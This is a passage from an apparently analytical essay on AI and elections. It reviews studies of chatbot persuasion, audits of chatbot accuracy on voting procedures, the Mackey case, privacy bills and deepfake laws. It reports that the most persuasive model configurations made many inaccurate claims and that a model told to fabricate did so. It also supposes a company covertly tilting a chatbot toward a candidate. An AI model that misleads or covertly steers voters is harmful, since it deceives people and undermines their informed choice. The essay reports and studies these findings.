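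Two large sets of experiments, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, make the first part of that argument harder to defend. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up with one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

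Several of their results bear directly on Lai's arguments:

- Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The written messages still moved people by about 7 points, and text of that kind is what most influence operations produce.
- Extra training made a small open-source model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. This supports Lai's view that powerful tools spread to people with few resources.
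- Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.
- Models persuaded best when they packed in factual claims, but the most persuasive versions were also less accurate. In the configuration built for maximum persuasion, the estimated effect was 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The result on personal information weakens one part of Lai's 2022 case, the fear that political actors will use data to tailor their messages. The experiment didn't test the use of data to choose recipients, such as sending a false polling place to one neighbourhood, so the result doesn't affect that part of her case.

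Falsehood itself didn't seem to make the models persuasive either. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. The inaccuracies look more like a by-product of making many claims.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments conducted before real elections. (This is a different team from the Lin and colleagues who tested deepfake detectors.) Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged a few messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about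 10 points. Forbidding the model to use facts and evidence cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland, according to a summary of the paper. Removing personalisation made no significant difference.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare these figures with the effect of political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison needs care because the units differ. Someone who moves from 40 to 43 on a scale of support still prefers the other candidate and will probably vote the same way.

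The earlier studies in *Science* and *Nature* mostly compared talking to a model with having no conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with skilled people, including four world debating champions, and the models were more persuasive.

### Why a campaign is different

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and those in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). One expert who commented on the *Science* paper for Science Media Centre Spain listed payment and prior consent among the differences from a real campaign. An influence operation hides its purpose, which might make people less wary, but it can't pay a random sample of voters to listen.

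The number of votes an AI system changes depends on how many people it talks to as well as how persuasive it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that talking to it changes the vote of 3% of people who do so. If 2% of a million voters talk to it, 600 votes change. If half of them do, 15,000 change. The experiments give evidence about how persuasive these conversations are, but not about how many voters would have them. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their results, since it's unclear whether people will sustain demanding political conversations with AI when no survey requires it.

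A campaign's chatbot may reach the wrong voters. In the American experiment, the models moved voters who opposed a candidate more than those who already supported the candidate, but people who open a candidate's chatbot probably like the candidate already. Part of the effect could also fade or cancel out, because the other side can use a chatbot too and voters hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns in the weeks before they vote.

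But Simon and Altay's point about reaching an audience may weaken with time. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a company that tilted a popular chatbot towards one candidate would already have an audience. Campaigns and covert operations also reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

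There is now more evidence against the view that AI can't change people's beliefs. The evidence still supports the 2025 position that nobody has measured AI's effect on votes, and it doesn't settle whether Simon and Altay are right that this effect is small.

### Wrong answers about voting, and the 2026 midterms

Lai and her co-authors also listed accidental errors among the fears about AI, and these are easier to test. In September 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* examined how accurately and completely six leading models answer questions about American election procedures, and how the answers differ between languages. According to the report, about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, though only a small proportion of voters knowingly consult them about politics and elections.

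In a separate audit, Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that answers about who can vote, and when, where and how to do so, were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Lai wrote in 2022 about election disinformation in languages other than English, and the lower accuracy in Spanish puts some of the same voters at a disadvantage, though no one intended it.

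Bode and Groome also cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one question about procedure, and 5% to 8% of the answers were wrong, about four to six adults in every thousand would have received a wrong answer. The true figure may be lower, because most of them probably asked about other things and some will have checked elsewhere. It may also be higher, because the survey may miss people who read an AI Overview without thinking of it as a chatbot. The estimate is rough, but errors on this scale would be unimportant in most contests, though not in a very close one.

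Bode and Groome's article appeared on 19 November, about two weeks after the midterms, and draws on a workshop held just before them. They report that election officials worry mainly about inaccurate AI answers and about AI content undermining trust in the process. They do not estimate how many votes AI changed, and they write that fundamental questions remain about the technology's reliability and effectiveness.

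Outside researchers may find it hard to do better. Three weeks before the election, DiResta (2026) warned in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that shrinking access to platform data makes claims about Russian bots harder to check. Warren's team avoided this problem in the Zelensky study by counting posts through a commercial monitoring service. Their method works when a lie contains a word that nobody was using before, such as "Cartier", but not when it contains only ordinary words, as a false polling date does.

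## The safeguards Lai proposes and what became of them

Lai's 2022 Brookings article ends by proposing that Congress extend voter-intimidation law to online deception, pass a federal privacy law, and create an agency to oversee technology companies. The first proposal would punish lies such as a false polling date, though these may be hard to trace. Congress had adopted none of the three by late 2026. Lai's later recommendations concern research, content moderation and the institutions that people rely on for information. Very few of them deal specifically with AI-generated content.

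### A crime of lying about how to vote

Section 11 of the Voting Rights Act forbids anyone to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" a person who is trying to vote. The Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871 forbids conspiring to use force, intimidation or threats to stop someone from voting. Lai wanted Congress to extend these protections online through a provision of the For the People Act, a large package of election reforms. The provision would have made it a federal crime to intimidate voters online or to spread disinformation there about when and where to vote. She called this an expansion of platform liability, though the crime she describes would apply mainly to the people who post the disinformation. The Senate had blocked the bill in 2021, the year before she wrote, and Congress hasn't enacted the provision since.

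The case of Douglass Mackey shows how prosecutors manage without it. Mackey posted on Twitter under the name Ricky Vaughn and had 51,000 followers by September 2016, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the appeal ruling that ended the case. In the week before the presidential election, he posted two images, one in English and one in Spanish, telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925. He also reposted a third. Americans cannot vote by text message, but about 5,000 people sent the text.

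In January 2021 the Justice Department charged him under Section 241, a Reconstruction-era statute that makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to injure someone in the exercise of a legal right. A jury convicted him in March 2023, after telling the judge more than once that it couldn't agree on a verdict. The judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. In July 2025 the appeals court reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal.

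Both sides accepted that Mackey would have committed no crime under Section 241 if he had posted the images on his own. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that he had knowingly agreed with other people to stop Clinton's supporters from voting. They pointed to a private Twitter group called the War Room, whose members had discussed similar posts. But the group received more than 600 messages a day, only 12 messages in total were about the plan, and prosecutors couldn't show that Mackey had read any of those 12. He had found his two images on 4chan, a public message board.

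The judges assumed for the sake of argument that tricking people out of voting counts as injuring their right to vote, but they didn't decide the question, so a future defendant can still contest it. They also didn't settle the free-speech objection. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a law review that had called the prosecution's precedent "a dangerous one" for First Amendment protections online.

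If Lai is right that cheap tools let more people attempt a deception, the conspiracy requirement will become a bigger obstacle, because someone who can write the message, make the picture and post it needs no accomplice. Even Kramer, who did pay helpers, maintained that none of them knew his plan. The provision Lai favoured would cover a person acting alone, unlike the section of the Klan Act that she cites.

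A criminal law like this would mostly work by deterring people, because the courts are too slow to correct a lie before polling day. Mackey's posts were more than four years old when prosecutors charged him. The useful response in 2016 came from the Clinton campaign, which had seen similar images circulating and raised the alarm before he posted his. By 2 November the company that controlled the number was sending an automatic reply saying the advertisement had no connection with the campaign. About 98% of the people who texted received it, and the government presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone into not voting.

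Civil suits may be easier to win than prosecutions. The successful suit over the fake Biden call relied on the Voting Rights Act, so existing law covers some of what Lai wanted to add, at least for telephone calls.

### A federal privacy law

Lai's second proposal addresses the data behind microtargeting. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which had just appeared in Congress when she wrote, would have prohibited companies from collecting or using data to discriminate. It would also have required them to collect no more data than they needed, known as data minimisation, and given individuals a limited right to sue. Someone planning to send a false notice to Black voters would have had less data to buy. The full House never voted on the bill.

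House Republicans proposed a different bill, the SECURE Data Act, in 2026. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), it would let people have their data deleted and opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, and it would require companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. If those rules covered political groups and treated precise location as sensitive, a group like CatholicVote would need churchgoers' consent before geofencing their church.

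The bill gives individuals no right to sue and leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Its minimisation rule limits companies to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they have disclosed. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the committee that businesses could therefore carry on as before, as long as they described their practices in a privacy policy that few people read.

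The fiercest dispute is over the bill's effect on state laws. Twenty-two states have privacy laws, and the bill would override any state law related to its provisions. Republicans argue that the current mix of state laws confuses businesses and leaves people in the other states unprotected. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, said the bill would weaken protection in states such as Maryland and California and would even invalidate state laws on robocalls. If he is right about robocalls, the bill could give voters one protection against election deception but remove another. Quinlan (2026) reported in September, in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, that experts saw little chance of any such law passing that year.

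The electoral case for a privacy law has weakened since 2022, because the British persuasion experiments found little gain from tailoring messages to individuals. A law could still make it harder to choose whom to deceive, but one aimed at social media companies would probably not have stopped Kramer from getting his list of voters. But elections aren't the only reason for protecting privacy. Lai also mentions targeted advertising that deprived minority communities of opportunities in jobs, housing and banking.

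### An agency for the platforms

Lai credits the third proposal to Tom Wheeler, a Brookings scholar. He suggested a federal agency that would focus on digital companies and work alongside the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. It would set standards for how social media companies should limit misinformation and prevent privacy abuses.

Lai's reason was that each company wrote its own rules and could change them at will. Facebook had banned political advertisements after the 2020 election and then allowed them again, and Spotify had recently abandoned a two-year ban. Researchers and civil rights groups had also repeatedly caught companies failing to enforce their own policies. A false story can move from one platform to another, so a strict rule on one achieves little.

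The main objection is that an official body would have to decide what counts as misinformation. Lai's article includes a cautionary example, the Disinformation Governance Board, which the government had recently created and then put on hold after a public backlash. An agency that only checked whether companies followed their published rules would be easier to defend than one that wrote the rules, but it would do less, since a company could satisfy it by promising very little. Congress has not created either kind of agency.

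### Election disinformation in other languages

In October 2022 Lai and Tang wrote about voters whom English-language moderation misses, chiefly Asian American and Latino communities. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had revealed that 87% of the company's spending against misinformation went to English-language content. Research had similar gaps. In one review of 21 empirical studies of disinformation on social media, 14 looked only at Facebook and Twitter. Few people had studied WeChat, a Chinese-owned app that had about 19 million daily users in the United States in 2020.

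Private messaging makes the problem harder. WhatsApp and some similar apps use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipients can read a message. Neither the company nor an outside researcher can see a false claim in a family group chat, let alone remove it. Lai and Tang describe Spanish-language political influencers who build an audience on YouTube or Facebook and then move the discussion to private groups on WhatsApp or Telegram. Radio and newspapers carry the same stories, so a rumour can leave social media and come back later.

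Translation doesn't solve this, because different communities believe different lies. In 2020, stories portraying Biden as a communist appealed to older Vietnamese Americans who feared communist government, while voters from Cuba and Venezuela were more receptive to the claim that he favoured Castro-style socialism. Lai and Tang have separate recommendations for four groups:

- Researchers should repeat existing studies in other languages and on other platforms, and recruit colleagues who know the communities.
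- Platforms should share data with researchers, and pay for moderators with the right languages and cultural knowledge.
- Civil society groups, which are often the first to notice a false story, need grants and closer links with researchers and companies. One of their examples is the Xīn Shēng Project, which second-generation Chinese Americans started in order to answer misinformation on WeChat.
- Governments should require more transparency from companies and work towards international standards, with the European Union's disinformation code as a model.

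The third recommendation matters most for private groups, because moderators cannot read encrypted messages, but a relative or trusted local organisation in the chat can answer a rumour. The fourth is difficult because, as Lai and Tang acknowledge, a company based abroad may refuse to cooperate. Contrary to the hope for more shared data, DiResta warned in October 2026 that researchers' access to platform data was shrinking.

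### Information integrity, and second thoughts about it

Information integrity is a policy goal for the quality of an information ecosystem. The term comes from information security, where it means the data in a closed system, such as a company's database, is accurate, consistent and reliable. In March 2024 Yadav and Lai argued that governments were borrowing the term without adapting it to a society in which nobody controls all the information. They redefined the three original components and added three more. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

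| Component | Meaning | What it might involve at an election |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Information is correct or precise | Fact-checkers correct a false polling date |
| Consistency | People have steady access to information | The election office's website stays online |
| Reliability | Sources are of good quality, independent and able to survive | A local newspaper can afford to report on the count |
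| Fidelity | Audiences understand a message as its sender meant it | Voters understand the official notice in their own language |
| Safety | People can take part without danger | Officials protect voters' accounts from hackers |
| Transparency | Governments are open about their work with companies and civil society | Officials publish the requests they make to platforms |

A government would sort its existing programmes under these headings to see which headings are empty. Yadav and Lai recommend doing this before a crisis, for each of the four stages of emergency management: prevention, preparedness, response and recovery. A country might find that it pays for a great deal of fact-checking but has no plan for an internet outage on election day. The scheme helps officials notice such gaps, but it doesn't measure how much any programme achieves. Yadav and Lai concede that fidelity is perhaps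 the hardest component to measure, because it depends on what happens in the audience's minds.

In *Multilateral Efforts on Information Integrity*, Yadav, Wanless and Lai (2026) criticized lists of this kind, including one that Yadav and Lai had helped to write. They reviewed 48 documents published between 2000 and early 2024. Thirty defined information integrity, but only six of those explained what each of their attributes meant. They judged the definitions by criteria from the political scientist John Gerring, who thought that a good concept shouldn't need a list of half a dozen attributes. Yadav and Lai's 2024 article lists six, taken from the Carnegie team's 2023 report on emergencies. The chapter identifies that report's definition as one of the two longest in the sample and calls it "imperfect".

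The chapter's main change is to separate three things that most definitions combine. The first is the integrity of the information itself, which should start from accuracy, consistency and reliability. The second is the integrity of the system through which people produce and share information. The third is the result a government hopes for, such as citizens who can make informed choices. Under this division, safety and transparency in the 2024 list mostly describe the system, as does consistency, which Yadav and Lai had redefined as steady access.

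In practice, one initiative might call for regulating the media's accuracy while another defends the media's freedom from political control, and both could claim to be promoting information integrity. Yadav and colleagues also worry that increasingly authoritarian governments will misuse a vague term. They suggest that governments first agree on what they want to achieve, then choose a short list of attributes they can measure, and consult the public, perhaps through citizens' assemblies, but they don't offer a finished replacement. The concept is therefore less settled in 2026 than it appeared in 2024, though the reasons are clearer.

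### What experts in 29 countries told Lai

In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published Lai's findings from interviews with 54 experts on 29 countries in Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The interviews, with academics and civil society researchers, took place between August and November 2023. Lai notes that the sample probably overrepresents democracies, where these experts can work more freely. Their answers are informed opinion rather than measurements of what the public believes.

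Experts on every continent objected to the assumption that people believe a story just because it circulates. Gregory Gondwe, who grew up in Zambia, said people around him would "consume news for fun" without letting it shape their view of the world. Nearly everyone from countries with prominent state media said that audiences don't take state media at face value. Lai concluded that policymakers should avoid overreacting to misinformation when they have no independent evidence that people believe it. That evidence will differ by country. In Uganda, for example, some people repost others' opinions because they are afraid to publish their own, so a researcher who ignored reposts would misjudge public feeling.

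The experts also thought that how well a remedy fits local habits often matters more than which remedy is chosen. Written warnings are useless to people who cannot read. In Chile, where mobile data is expensive, false stories tend to spread as pictures rather than links, so taking down links achieves less than it would elsewhere. An American tool for detecting bots wrongly flagged many real Brazilians as bots because it treated heavy use of hashtags and punctuation as a sign of automation. These findings are in tension with the hope Lai and Tang expressed in their essay for international rules on removing disinformation that would not depend on any language or context.

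In the most serious warning, experts from Indonesia, Morocco, Türkiye and Venezuela said that their governments had used laws against disinformation to suppress free speech. In 2023, when UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, drafted guidelines that recommended more regulation of platforms, over forty organisations in Asia and the Pacific campaigned against them. UNESCO softened the text and replaced "regulation" with "governance". Lai responded that people who write global guidelines should state clearly when a measure suits only democracies. She doesn't discuss her own 2022 proposal for a digital agency, but it carries a milder form of the same danger, since a government hostile to its critics could inherit the agency.

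### Laws on election deepfakes

Nearly all of these proposals would make sense even if generative AI did not exist. They deal with personal data, the conduct of platforms, the health of institutions and false statements about voting. Many legislatures have instead regulated AI content. Thirty-one American states have enacted laws on election deepfakes, according to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026), an opinion piece published on the day of the midterms.

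Such laws face a strong constitutional objection. In *United States v. Alvarez*, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment generally protects even lies, and courts are especially wary of restrictions on political speech. California's AB 2839 covered "materially deceptive" content that was digitally created or altered, from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it. Almost anyone who received the content could sue. A federal court blocked the law in 2024 and struck it down permanently in 2025, because it also covered parody and satire and because the state could have relied on people to answer false speech with true speech. Hawaii's law was also struck down in January 2026.

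Texas has had a much narrower law since 2019. It covers only fabricated videos that show a real person doing something that never happened. The maker must intend to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result, and the video must circulate within 30 days of an election. The law is still in force, though nobody has challenged it as seriously as California's. It would not have covered the fake Biden call, which was audio only. Even a law that covered the Talarico video would have been little use against the Russian operation that researchers connected to it.

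Powers Gardner and Cleland would rather punish the conduct whatever the technology, which is close to what Lai recommended in 2022. The court that struck down California's law, they note, suggested that a narrow rule against false statements about the mechanics of voting might survive. That makes Lai's first proposal less likely to be struck down than most deepfake laws, and it would cover a typed message as well as a cloned voice. But Powers Gardner and Cleland would focus on candidates, campaigns and paid consultants rather than on every user who shares a clip. That limit would probably have spared Mackey, but the provision Lai supported would not have.

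Besides the difficulty of protecting free speech, governments are struggling to enforce their rules before misleading content reaches voters, as Badgi (2026) observes in *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up*. Taiwan amended its election law in May 2023 so that a candidate who appears in a suspected deepfake can ask the police to examine it. If they confirm that it is fake, the candidate can demand its removal, and platforms have two days to comply, which is a long time in the last week of a campaign. According to Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, nobody has reported an election deepfake through this procedure in three years. Lin blames the safeguards that legislators added to protect free expression.

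The British Electoral Commission is developing a faster safeguard, an AI system to alert candidates to significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearance, as Ball (2026) reported in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, has cited a deepfake from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to announce that she was withdrawing and that the election was off. The video urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly won anyway, but Rangarajan predicted that a similar video in Britain would shift a significant number of votes. An alert doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and it would give a candidate time to reply, much as the Clinton campaign did in 2016. However, the system depends on accurate detection, and detectors have performed worst on political videos.
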